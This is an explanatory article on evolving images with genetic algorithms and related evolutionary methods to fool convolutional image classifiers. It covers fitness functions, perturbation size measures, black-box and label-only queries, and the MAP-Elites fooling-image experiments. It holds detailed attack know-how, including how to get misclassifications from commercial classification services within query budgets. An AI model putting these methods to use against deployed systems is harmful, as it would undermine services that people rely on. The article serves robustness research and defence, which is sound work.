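# Evolving images with genetic algorithms to change the output of convolutional image classifiers

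## How a classifier scores an image and how evolutionary search works

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that labels images by applying small learned filters across them. Given an image, it returns a score for each label in its list, such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who can submit images and read the scores can search for images that receive a label no person would give them, without knowing anything else about the network. A genetic algorithm does this by imitating natural selection. It randomly varies a collection of candidate images, keeps those whose scores are closest to the searcher's goal, and repeats.

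Some of the resulting images look like television static or abstract patterns, and others are ordinary photographs with a change that most people would not notice. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) says such inputs are worth studying because an attacker might exploit them and because they suggest that deep networks are not robust, meaning that small changes to the input can disrupt the output.

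### From pixel values to a label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A grey pixel is stored as one number, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour pixel as three. A trained classifier is a fixed function of that list. Course notes from Stanford University describe the network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. "Differentiable" means that anyone with the network's weights can calculate how each score would change if a given pixel value changed slightly. The list of those rates of change is the gradient.

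Layers of filters sit between the network's input and its output. A filter is a small grid of weights learned during training. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, which produces a map of where the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so later layers can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five such layers and 60 million parameters, which became known as AlexNet. Much of the early work on deceptive images used it.

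The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A step named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(k))]

If a classifier gives the classes cat, dog and truck logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cat has the largest probability, so it is the winning label, and 0.67 is the classifier's confidence in it.

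Softmax divides a total probability of one among the listed classes, so even an image of pure static has all its probability assigned to those classes unless the designers have added one for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a search can raise the confidence in "truck" by raising the truck logit or lowering the others. The top label changes only when one class overtakes another, but the probabilities usually shift slightly with every change to the pixels, so a search can use them to measure progress long before the label changes.

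Three public datasets recur in this research. MNIST, described by LeCun, Cortes and Burges in *The MNIST Database*, contains handwritten digits, with training examples from about 250 writers. CIFAR-10, described by Krizhevsky in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains small colour images in ten non-overlapping classes, including frogs, ships and airplanes. ImageNet is far larger, with 14,197,122 images in the full collection according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Most experiments use the subset from the annual competition described in that paper. This subset consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one of 1,000 labels. The counts for it below come from ImageNet's download page.

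| Dataset | Images | Classes | Size of one image | Values in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| ImageNet (competition subset) | 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | 1,000 | varies; 256 × 256, colour, is a common working size | 196,608 at that size |

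Trying every possible image is infeasible even in the smallest of these formats. An MNIST-sized image has 784 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows 256 to the power 784 images, or roughly 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. A search therefore has to choose which images to try next based on the scores of those it has already tried.

### One cycle of a genetic algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is any search that varies candidates at random and keeps the better ones. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general loop in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*: create a population, select parents according to fitness, produce offspring from them, choose the next population from parents and offspring together, and repeat from parent selection until a stopping rule applies. A genetic algorithm (GA) is an evolutionary algorithm that produces offspring by crossover and mutation.

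Suppose the aim is an image that an MNIST classifier labels "7" with high confidence. The search might start with a population of 100 images, each a list of 784 random numbers. Each image's fitness is the probability the classifier assigns to "7" for that image. These probabilities may be tiny at first, say 0.002 for one image and 0.0005 for another, but the differences are enough to rank the images.

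The program then selects parents. In one common scheme, it draws three images at random and makes the fittest a parent, then does the same for a second parent. Fitter images become parents more often, but weaker ones still have some chance, which preserves variety in the population.

Crossover combines the two parents into a child. The child can take the value at each of the 784 positions from either parent at random, or take its upper rows from one parent and its lower rows from the other. The aim is for the child to inherit useful parts of both. Specialists disagree about how much crossover adds beyond mutation alone.

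Mutation then changes a few of the child's values at random, which can introduce values that neither parent has. At a rate of 1%, about eight of the 784 values change. A rate that is too high ruins good candidates, while one that is too low leaves the search with too little variation to select from.

Many genetic algorithms also use elitism, which means they copy the best image, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. The best fitness in the population then never falls, as long as the classifier always gives the same output for the same image. In this example, the new population consists of one elite image and 99 children. The searcher scores the children and repeats the cycle until an image reaches a chosen confidence, the number of generations or submitted images reaches a limit, or fitness stops improving.

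The search does not need the network's weights or gradients. Dong and colleagues give this as a main reason for using evolution against deployed systems, which may return only labels or scores. However, the search may need a great many evaluations, and the population can fill up with near-copies of one mediocre image, after which crossover produces nothing new. The search also depends on graded feedback. If fitness were 1 for "labelled 7" and 0 for everything else, every image in the first generation would probably score 0, and the search would do no better than random guessing until an image happened to be labelled 7.

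Two relatives of the GA also appear often in this research. Differential evolution (DE) makes a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to a third, so the spread of the population determines the step size. Evolution strategies make new candidates by adding random noise to lists of real numbers, and they adjust the size and sometimes the shape of that noise during the search.

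### Adversarial examples and fooling images

Research on deceptive images for deep networks took off with a result from 2013 that involved no evolution. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from an image x that a network classified correctly, picked some other label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

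Here f is the classifier, and pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimiser. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a very close image that the network got wrong. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They called such images adversarial examples.

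Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, using networks without convolutional layers. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none. They concluded that adversarial examples are hard to find by sampling at random around an image. An evolutionary search also varies images at random, so any advantage it has over plain noise comes from selection, which accumulates the few variations that help. They also found that adversarial examples made for one network could mislead another, though the share that did ranged from 2% to 87.1% across pairs of different MNIST models.

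In current usage, an adversarial example is an input made to get a wrong answer, usually by changing a correctly classified image too little to alter what a person sees. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress that the perturbation is a deliberate worst case and trace the weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour.

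In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms to produce what they called fooling images. People could not recognise these images, but CNNs assigned them to familiar classes, often with over 99% confidence.

The search for an adversarial example starts from a real picture and has to keep it recognizable. If the picture shows a lion, a person should still see a lion in the result. A search for a fooling image can start from random values or a random pattern, and it only has to keep the pixel values within the legal range. A person who looks at the result sees static or an abstract design. The classifier's mistake also differs. It gives the altered lion the wrong label, whereas no label in its list is correct for static, so its mistake there is to assign one of them high confidence. An ordinary classifier has to name some class,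 but it could spread its probability thinly over many of them.

### The size of a change

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image with a number, because a program cannot directly check whether the change is "too small to notice". Three measures are common, and a four-pixel grey image is enough to show how they differ. If the original pixel values are (100, 150, 200, 50) and the altered ones are (100, 153, 196, 50), the perturbation is (0, 3, −4, 0).

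- The L0 size is the number of values that changed: 2.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of 3² + 4²: 5.
- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value: 4.

The measures can rank the same changes differently. Adding 2 to all four pixels gives an L0 size of 4, an L2 size of 4 and an L-infinity size of 2. Adding 6 to one pixel gives sizes of 1, 6 and 6. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller by L0 but larger by the other two measures. A limit on L0 allows large changes to a few pixels, while a limit on L-infinity allows small changes to every pixel.

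Published figures may not be directly comparable. In papers that scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, the L2 size of 5 above becomes about 0.02. L2 also grows with the number of values in the image. Changing every value by one step gives an L2 size of 28 on an MNIST digit and about 443 on a 256 × 256 colour image. For L0, Serban and colleagues count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change, whereas counting each changed value can give up to three for the same pixel.

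They also question whether small changes deserve so much attention. A classifier does not distinguish a small perturbation from a large one, and in many uses no person inspects its inputs, so an attacker may have little reason to be subtle. They think small perturbations matter mainly for robustness, since sensor wear and other slight disturbances should not change a classifier's output.

### The searcher's goal and access

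A targeted search aims for one chosen wrong label, such as "ostrich", while an untargeted search accepts any wrong label. The untargeted goal is never harder to reach, because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. An untargeted search requires the image to have a correct label, so the distinction applies mainly to adversarial examples. A search for a fooling image normally has a target class.

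In a white-box setting, the searcher has the network's weights and can compute gradients, as Szegedy and colleagues did. In a black-box setting, the searcher sees only the network's outputs, which Serban and colleagues compare to consulting an oracle. They also add a grey-box setting for partial knowledge, such as which dataset the developers used for training. Some black-box systems return a probability for every class, while others return only the winning label. A GA that uses confidence as its fitness needs the probabilities.

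A query is one image submitted and one answer received. Queries are the natural measure of effort in black-box work, because each takes time and an operator may charge for them or cap them. The MNIST search described earlier, with 100 images and one elite, would use close to 20,000 queries in 200 generations.

### Decisions before a search begins

Setting up such a search involves six choices. The first is the starting point, noise or a photograph, which largely determines whether the result will be a fooling image or an adversarial example. A search that starts from a photograph also needs a measure of change and a limit on it, for example that no value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255. The encoding represents an image, or a change to one, as the list of values that evolution alters. It can hold every pixel value separately or something much shorter, such as the positions and new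 colours of a few pixels, or a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The fitness function converts the classifier's output into a score for ranking candidates and may subtract a penalty for large changes. The last two choices are the search method (a GA, differential evolution or something else) and the query limit.

These choices constrain one another. With a limit of 5,000 queries, a population of 100 can evolve for only about 50 generations, which is very few for improving 196,608 separate pixel values by random mutation. That limit is a good reason to choose a shorter encoding, even though the search then cannot produce some images.

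## Writing the fitness function

Selection acts on fitness alone, so an unwanted image with a high score spreads through the population as readily as a good one would.

In this section, t is the target label, y is the photograph's correct label, and log is the natural logarithm. As in the softmax formula, p(i) is the probability of class i and k is the number of classes.

| Fitness | Formula | Goal | Value that guarantees the goal |
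|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | p(t) | label t | above 0.5 |
| One minus true-class probability | 1 − p(y) | any wrong label | above 1 − 1/k |
| Log odds | log p(t) − log(sum of all other probabilities) | label t | above 0 |
| Log margin | log p(t) − log(largest other probability) | label t | above 0 |

### Target probability and true-class probability

The MNIST search described earlier used p(t), the simplest choice. Any value above 0.5 makes t the top label, because the other classes share less than half. Below 0.5, p(t) is a poor measure of how close an image is to being labelled t. An image with p(t) = 0.30 gets label t if its strongest rival class has 0.29, but is far from getting it if that rival has 0.65.

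An untargeted search can use 1 − p(y), which rewards any loss of confidence in the correct label, but this can rank a failed attack above a successful one. In a ten-class problem, an image with p(y) = 0.15 and about 0.094 in each other class has a fitness of 0.85, even though the classifier still labels it correctly. An image with p(y) = 0.45 and 0.50 in one wrong class is misclassified, but its fitness is only 0.55. *MoCo-EA* (2026) avoids this by ranking every success above every failure and using the true-class probability only to order the images within each group.

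Overlapping labels cause a different problem. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, attacked a photograph that a standard ImageNet network labelled "tabby" with 60.8% confidence, "tiger cat" with 30.4% and "Egyptian cat" with 7.4%. Before any change, 1 − p(y) is already 0.39, and a search could finish by making "tiger cat" the top label, even though the image would still be classified as a cat. They counted six cat labels as correct, so the search had to make a label outside that group the top one.

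A score that rewards general confusion is further from the goal. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved the input to a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a chosen digit or object. Their first fitness function was one minus the classifier's largest output probability, whichever class that was for. A picture of a 7 that the classifier labels "1" with 99% confidence is a clear error, but it scores 0.01, close to the minimum. Their second function adds 1 − p(y) to one minus the gap between the top two classes' probabilities. Of 1.5 million generated digits, 24% were successful attacks with the first function and 35% with the second, against a classifier without convolutional layers. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also count near-ties between the top two labels as attacks, so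 confusion was part of their aim, but someone who needs a definite wrong label has little reason to reward it.

### Log odds and log margin

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered using p(t) as the fitness function for *GenAttack*, a GA that makes small targeted changes to images, but chose the log odds, log[p(t) / (1 − p(t))]. They found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other classes' probabilities as well. However, those probabilities add up to 1 − p(t), so their total falls whenever p(t) rises. The log odds increase with p(t), so the two scores put any set of images in the same order. A search that uses only the order, such as one with tournaments and elitism, makes the same choices with either score.

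GenAttack does use the size of the fitness. An image's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to exp(fitness / τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. The two early images in the MNIST example have target probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005. With τ = 1 and p(t) as the fitness, the better image is only 1.0015 times as likely to become a parent, so there is almost no selection. With log odds as the fitness, it is four times as likely. Lowering τ to 0.001 would fix this early problem for p(t) but make selection too strong later. An image at 0.99 would then be e^90 times as likely to become a parent as one at 0.90, and its near-copies would take over the population. With log odds and τ = 1, it would be 11 times as likely.

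The log margin compares the target label t only with the most probable other label. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, which cancels when the log probabilities are subtracted, so the log margin equals the target's logit minus the largest other logit. It is above zero exactly when t is the top label. The log margin and the log odds can rank two images differently.

| Candidate | Target | Other classes | Log odds | Log margin |
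|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.65, and 0.05 in total for the rest | −0.85 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.21 | −0.94 | −0.04 |

A has the higher log odds because its target probability is higher. B has the higher log margin and is nearly a success. Moving 0.006 of probability from the top rival to the target would change B's label, while A would need a shift of more than 0.17.

For a fooling image, where the aim is high confidence, the margin can be a worse fitness function than target probability or log odds. In a ten-class problem, an image with 0.40 on the target and the rest spread evenly has a log margin of 1.79, while an image with 0.80 on the target and 0.20 on one rival has a log margin of 1.39. The margin therefore ranks the 0.40 image first, while target probability and log odds both favor the 0.80 image.

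Log odds and margins are negative for most of a search, and some selection formulas can favor worse candidates when fitness is negative. In roulette selection, each candidate's chance is its fitness divided by the population's total. Two candidates with fitness −0.9 and −0.1 get chances of 0.9 and 0.1, so the worse one is selected nine times as often. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) printed this formula alongside a fitness that is negative until the attack succeeds, though its worked example has only positive values. Its search also keeps the best of the parents and offspring combined, which would still move the population toward higher fitness. GenAttack's printed crossover rule has the same fault. If the parents' fitness values are −1 and −3, the fitter parent supplies only a quarter of the child's values. Selecting by rank avoids the problem.

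### Saturation and plateaus

When a classifier is nearly certain of the correct label, even a useful mutation barely changes 1 − p(y). If a classifier gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.9999, a mutation that doubles the runner-up's probability from 0.00005 to 0.0001 raises 1 − p(y) by at most 0.00005. The same mutation raises the untargeted log margin, which is the log of the largest wrong probability minus log p(y), by 0.69. Using −log p(y) alone does not help, since it is almost equal to 1 − p(y) in this range.

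Selection by rank can work with tiny score differences as long as the classifier reports them. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, images with slightly different scores can tie. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so once a fooling-image search gets past that point, the target class's probability p(t) is exactly 1 for every good candidate. Computing 1 − p(t) then gives zero, and the log odds become infinite. The search can still compare these candidates by adding up the other classes' probabilities directly, because the same arithmetic stores very small numbers precisely.

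Ties of this kind create a plateau, a region where a mutation changes the image but not its fitness. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a paper on automated software testing, calls this property neutrality and distinguishes it from ruggedness, where a search gets stuck on one of many local peaks. A search stuck on a local peak needs larger jumps or a fresh start, because every small mutation lowers the score. On a plateau, a search that accepts equal scores can drift through small mutations until it reaches an edge. A flat fitness curve is therefore weak evidence that a search has finished. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) describes populations on such landscapes as going through long periods without improvement, broken by short bursts of rapid gain.

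GenAttack reduces its mutation rate and range each time the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations. This suits a population that keeps overshooting a nearby peak, but on a true plateau, smaller mutations would slow the population's drift across it. The GA in *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), which evolves the settings of a wrinkle-like distortion, responds to stagnation by drawing new random candidates.

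### Limits and penalties on size

A hard limit is the simplest way to keep a change small. If a mutation moves a pixel value past the limit, the program sets it back to the limit. GenAttack does this with an L-infinity limit, set at 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for ImageNet, or about 13 steps out of 255. The limit doesn't have to be weighted against the classifier's score. However, the fitness function doesn't reward changes smaller than the limit, so a change of 3 steps scores the same as a change of 13 if the classifier's output is the same.

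A penalty subtracts a multiple of the change's size from the fitness, which rewards smaller changes throughout. An example is p(t) − λ × (L2 size), where λ has to suit the scale of the classifier's score.

| Candidate | p(t) | L2 size | Fitness, λ = 0.001 | Fitness, λ = 0.1 | Fitness, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photograph | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Promising early step | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.030 | −0.02 | −0.47 |
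| Finished adversarial example | 0.90 | 2 | 0.898 | 0.70 | −1.10 |

With λ = 1, the unchanged photograph scores better than the finished example, so even a perfect search would return the photograph. With λ = 0.1, the finished example scores far better than the photograph, but the early step towards it scores worse. A search with elitism would keep the photograph, discard the step, and probably never reach the finished example. With λ = 0.001, the search can proceed, but halving the size of the finished change improves the fitness by only 0.001, so there is little pressure to shrink it.

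The effect of the penalty weight λ depends on which score the fitness function uses. Log odds and target probability rank images identically on their own, but subtracting the same penalty from each can produce different rankings because log odds cover a much wider range.

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used this objective for a change δ to an image:

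L(δ) = −log p(y) − α × (L2 size of δ)²

Their algorithm and tables maximise the function, although their text calls it a minimisation problem. Minimising it would increase confidence in the correct label and enlarge the change. The values in the tables also fit the L2 size better than its square. At α = 100, a typical successful change by their GA on CIFAR-10 had an L2 size of about 2.8, which gives a penalty of about 280 unsquared or 810 squared. The average objective was −290.

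With weights that high, the classifier's output has almost no influence on the objective. Lowering p(y) from 0.99 to 0.01 adds only 4.6, while the penalty is in the hundreds. With changes of up to 0.1 per value, the GA's success rate was 24.7% without a penalty, 81.8% at α = 1 and 33.8% at α = 100. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty pulls the population towards changes that are both small and effective.

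*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) evolves a single change to apply to many images. It combines a penalty with dynamic scheduling and reports smaller changes and more classifier errors than earlier methods. It also changes several other parts of the algorithm, so the gain may not come from the penalty.

### POBA-GA's two-stage penalty

Chen and colleagues dealt with the blocked early steps by leaving out the penalty until an image succeeds. Their untargeted fitness starts from a margin in plain probabilities:

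P = (largest wrong probability) − p(y)

A candidate that still has its correct label gets fitness P. A candidate with a wrong label gets

P − α × Z / Zmax

where Z is the size of its change and Zmax is the largest size in the population when the attack first succeeded. They set α = 3, because larger values hardly reduced the size any further while P was still about 0.9.

Under the printed formula, an image's score can drop so far when it first succeeds that it ranks below every failure. A new success with P = 0.10 and the largest change in its generation scores −2.90, while a failure can never score below −1. The high reported success rates suggest that this seldom mattered or that the program handled it differently. Ranking successes first, as *MoCo-EA* does, would remove the problem.

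The targeted version replaces P with p(t) − p(y), the target class's probability minus the correct label's. This score ignores every other class. If the target has probability 0.30, the correct label 0.05 and a third class 0.65, the score is still positive at 0.25, but the network chooses the third class instead of the target. On 50 ImageNet images, the targeted attack succeeded for 80% to 84%, depending on the network.

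The untargeted attack succeeded on all 1,000 MNIST images and all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested. Across three ImageNet networks, it succeeded on 95% to 98% of 250 images. The table compares the attack with other black-box methods on one of these networks, VGG19. ZOO and AutoZOOM estimate gradients from queries, while Boundary Attack starts with a large change that already fools the classifier and shrinks that change using only the returned labels.

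| Method | Success rate | Queries | Size of change (per-pixel L2, millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POBA-GA | 96% | 3,786 | 15 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 4,647 | 62 |
| ZOO | 90% | 235,272 | 39 |
| Boundary Attack | 72% | 125,000 | 0.35 |

POBA-GA reached its first success after 536 queries, against 1,686 for AutoZOOM, and used the rest to make the change to the image smaller. On CIFAR-10, however, AutoZOOM used fewer queries, 103 against 381 for POBA-GA. Chen and colleagues attribute much of POBA-GA's high success rate to the delayed penalty.

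Retraining the classifiers with POBA-GA's images in the training data reduced the attack's success rate to between 26% and 34%. Retraining on images from five gradient-based attacks left the rate at 70% to 88%. In the first case, the same attack produced the training and test images, so the lower rate is little evidence that the classifiers would resist a new attack.

### Pareto fronts

The search can treat the classifier's score and the size of the change as separate objectives, which avoids having to choose a weight. Lower is better for both, and one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. For example, four candidates might have true-class probabilities and L2 sizes of (0.99, 0), (0.60, 1.0), (0.70, 1.5) and (0.20, 2.5). The candidate at (0.60, 1.0) dominates the one at (0.70, 1.5). No candidate dominates any of the other three, so those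 three form the Pareto front. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) calls this front the "adversarial frontier" when the candidates are image changes, and uses it to measure how robust a classifier is.

Selection then needs a way to rank candidates without a single score. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) first keeps the candidates on the front, then those that would be on it if the first group were removed, and so on. It breaks ties in favour of candidates in less crowded parts of the front. Suzuki and colleagues used an algorithm that splits the task into many single-score problems, each with its own weights, and solves them at the same time.

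The unchanged photograph is always on the Pareto front, because no change can be smaller than zero. Suzuki and colleagues put it in the first generation to mark one end of the trade-off. A drawback is that much of the population can consist of images with small changes that don't fool the classifier. To counter this, they added a constraint, such as requiring the true-class probability to be below 0.2.

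With that constraint, they searched for changes to one CIFAR-10 picture of a frog, trading the number of changed pixels against the total amount of change. One run, with a population of 500 over 1,000 generations, produced successful changes to between 15 and more than 400 pixels. The classifier had labelled the original "frog" with 99.28% confidence, and it labelled three of the altered images "deer" with 42% to 50% confidence. A penalty-based search would have needed a separate run for each trade-off, but most of the queries in the single run are wasted if the searcher wants only one adversarial example.

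### Measures closer to what people notice

L2 and L-infinity treat equal numerical changes as equally visible. Chen and colleagues thought this was wrong for their noise patterns: people could hardly tell apart the faintest ones, or the strongest ones, but could easily distinguish those in between. Their measure Z therefore passes each pixel's change, a, through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results:

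Z = sum over pixels of [1 / (1 + exp(c − m × |a|)) − 1 / (1 + exp(c))]

With the settings for human viewing, m = 10 and c = 5.8, increasing one pixel's change from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.014 to Z. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.240, and going from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.024. The search itself used m = 15 and c = 3, which separates small changes more strongly. After 5,000 queries on VGG19, a penalty based on Z gave changes about 25% smaller than a penalty based on L2, even when measured in L2. This is good evidence that Z helps the search, but the evidence that it matches human vision is weaker because it comes from a comparison of nine noise patterns.

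The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) used it to judge the results of a search that minimised −log p(t) + β × size, with β = 1. On MNIST, with an evolution strategy and a population of 100, the average SSIM was 0.812 without a penalty, 0.815 with an L2 penalty and 0.848 with an L-infinity penalty. With a population of 25, the three results were within 0.007 of each other. Luo and colleagues lean towards L-infinity for large populations but say they are not very confident.

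Their fitness function did not include SSIM, so SSIM could not guide the search. *When Surfaces Lie* computes both an adversarial score and a perceptual score for every candidate, and Zarzecki and Arabas plan to add a perceptual term to their objective. Computing such a term requires no classifier queries, because it depends only on the two images. The search must still combine it with the adversarial score, using a weight, a limit or a Pareto front.

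### Classifiers that return only labels

When a classifier returns labels without probabilities, almost every image near the original photograph gets the same answer. The search starts in the middle of a plateau. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, built a graded score from the labels of slightly noisy copies. If the classifier returns an ordered list of n labels, the score of one copy is

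R = n − (position of t in the list)

and the proxy score of the image is the average of R over 50 copies, each with random noise of up to 0.001 per value. An image well inside the target class keeps label t under noise, while one near the edge loses it in some copies, so the average indicates how secure the label is.

When the classifier returns only its top label (n = 1), the formula gives R = 0 if that label is t. A program that also gives 0 to a missing label would then score success and failure the same. Setting R to n + 1 minus the position of t, or to 0 if t is missing, avoids this. The proxy score is then the share of noisy copies labelled t, such as 0.62 for 31 copies out of 50.

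Noise that small is useful only near the edge of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore began with a photograph that already had the target label and gradually moved it towards the picture they wanted to disguise, while keeping the label. The noise is also only about a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so a service that accepts only whole-number values would round it away.

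They tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with an evolution strategy that estimates gradients. With all probabilities available, it succeeded for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded for 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries. In the top-label setting, each gradient estimate used 50 candidates and each candidate needed 50 noisy copies, so each step took 2,500 queries. They quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial service, at which the median top-label attack would cost about $6,500.

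Chen and colleagues tried a similar idea with POBA-GA, using 100 copies and much stronger noise. The success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the queries needed for a first success rose from 536 to 6,276. They describe this as an increase of about 100 times, but by their own figures it is about 12 times. Their attack needed far fewer queries than the one by Ilyas and colleagues, partly because any wrong label counted as success. Stronger noise makes the copies' labels vary even when the candidate is further from the edge of a class, which breaks up the plateau. But the average then describes how the classifier treats very noisy images, and the clean candidate may get a different label.

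### Averaging when the output is random

Some defended classifiers alter each input at random, so the same image gets a different score each time. A single query can make a mediocre candidate look excellent, and elitism then preserves that candidate. Against one such defence, Alzantot and colleagues switched from log odds to the log margin and averaged it over 32 queries per candidate. A search that keeps its best image should also rescore that image every generation, or an image with one lucky average can block better candidates indefinitely.

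Averaging reduces the noise slowly. If a candidate gets the target label t half the time, the share measured over 50 queries is typically off by about 0.07, and halving that error takes four times as many queries. Averaging the log margin can also favor a candidate that gets the target label less often. Suppose candidate C has a log margin of +1 in 24 of 32 runs and −8 in the other eight, while candidate D always has −0.5. D has the higher average, −0.5 against −1.25, but never gets the target label, while C gets it in three quarters of its runs.

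The opposite problem arises when an attack has to work every time. Suzuki and colleagues wanted to change a picture of a frog so that the classifier would get it wrong at any rotation up to 60 degrees. A low average probability for "frog" could hide one angle at which the classifier recognised it, so they minimised the standard deviation across angles as well as the average. At the nine angles they list, the probability of "frog" was at most 5.9%. The original picture fooled the classifier at only two of those angles.

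## Evolving an image from nothing until it receives a chosen label

A search that starts from nothing needs no penalty on the size of a change, so its fitness can be the target label's probability. Nguyen and colleagues ran the best-known search of this kind in 2014, against two CNNs. LeNet, a small network, misclassified 0.94% of MNIST digits, and a version of AlexNet gave the wrong top label for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers had hoped to evolve pictures that people could recognise, and had not set out to fool the networks.

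### One champion per class

A conventional GA aims at one label per run, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 runs. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, which evolves images for every label at once. It keeps an archive with one place per class, and each place holds the image that has scored highest for that class so far. The program starts with random images and then repeats four steps:

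1. Pick an archived image at random.
2. Copy it and mutate the copy.
3. Show the copy to the classifier and read the probability of every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats the archived image for a class, put the copy in that place.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the archived images have probabilities of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50 for their own classes. The program mutates a copy of the dog image, and the classifier gives the copy probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.03 for dog and 0.52 for truck. The copy replaces the archived cat and truck images because it scores higher than they do for those classes, while the original dog image stays in the archive. These steps don't include crossover, so the search is an evolutionary algorithm but not strictly a GA.

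*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a more general version. The user chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and each candidate competes only for the place that matches its features. In the search for fooling images, every candidate competes for all the places.

Mouret and Clune call it "goal switching" when an image evolved for one class turns out to be a good starting point for another. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues reported that MAP-Elites saved computing time without affecting their results, but did not show the data. Mouret and Clune cite a later experiment by the same group in which MAP-Elites reached higher scores than separate searches for each class.

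The shared archive also makes it hard to count the queries used for each class. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the ImageNet experiments and estimated that the originals used 2,000 or 8,000 queries per class, depending on the encoding. These figures are the total number of images divided by the 1,000 classes. But the classifier scored each image for all 1,000 classes, so every class could draw on the full two million or eight million images. Someone who wanted a single label might therefore need more than 2,000 queries.

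### Two ways to write an image

Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two encodings. The direct encoding stores separate values for each pixel. For MNIST this is one grey level, and for ImageNet it is a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Each value starts as a random number between 0 and 255 and initially has a 10% chance of mutating when the program copies the image. That chance halves every 1,000 generations.

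Taken literally, this schedule nearly stops the search before the end of the ImageNet runs with this encoding, which lasted 20,000 generations. At the start, an ImageNet-sized child differs from its parent in about 19,700 of its 196,608 values on average. This number falls to about 19 by generation 10,000 and 0.6 by generation 15,000, so most later children are exact copies of their parents.

The indirect encoding stores a formula for the image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The CPPN takes a pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y and outputs that pixel's grey level or colour. The program runs the CPPN once for every pixel to draw the image, then shows the image to the classifier. Stanley proposed CPPNs in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* as a simpler alternative to encodings that simulate the growth of an organism. A CPPN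 produces patterns by feeding simple functions into one another.

Each node in the CPPN applies a sine, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), a Gaussian (a bell curve) or a linear function. Suppose x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and a Gaussian node computes

g(x) = exp(−4x²)

The result is 1 in the centre, 0.37 at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and 0.02 at both edges. Squaring removes the sign of x, so g(−x) = g(x). If the rest of the CPPN receives x only through this node, it gives each pixel on the left the same colour as its mirror image on the right, so the whole picture is symmetrical. A mutation that connects x directly to a later node can break the symmetry.

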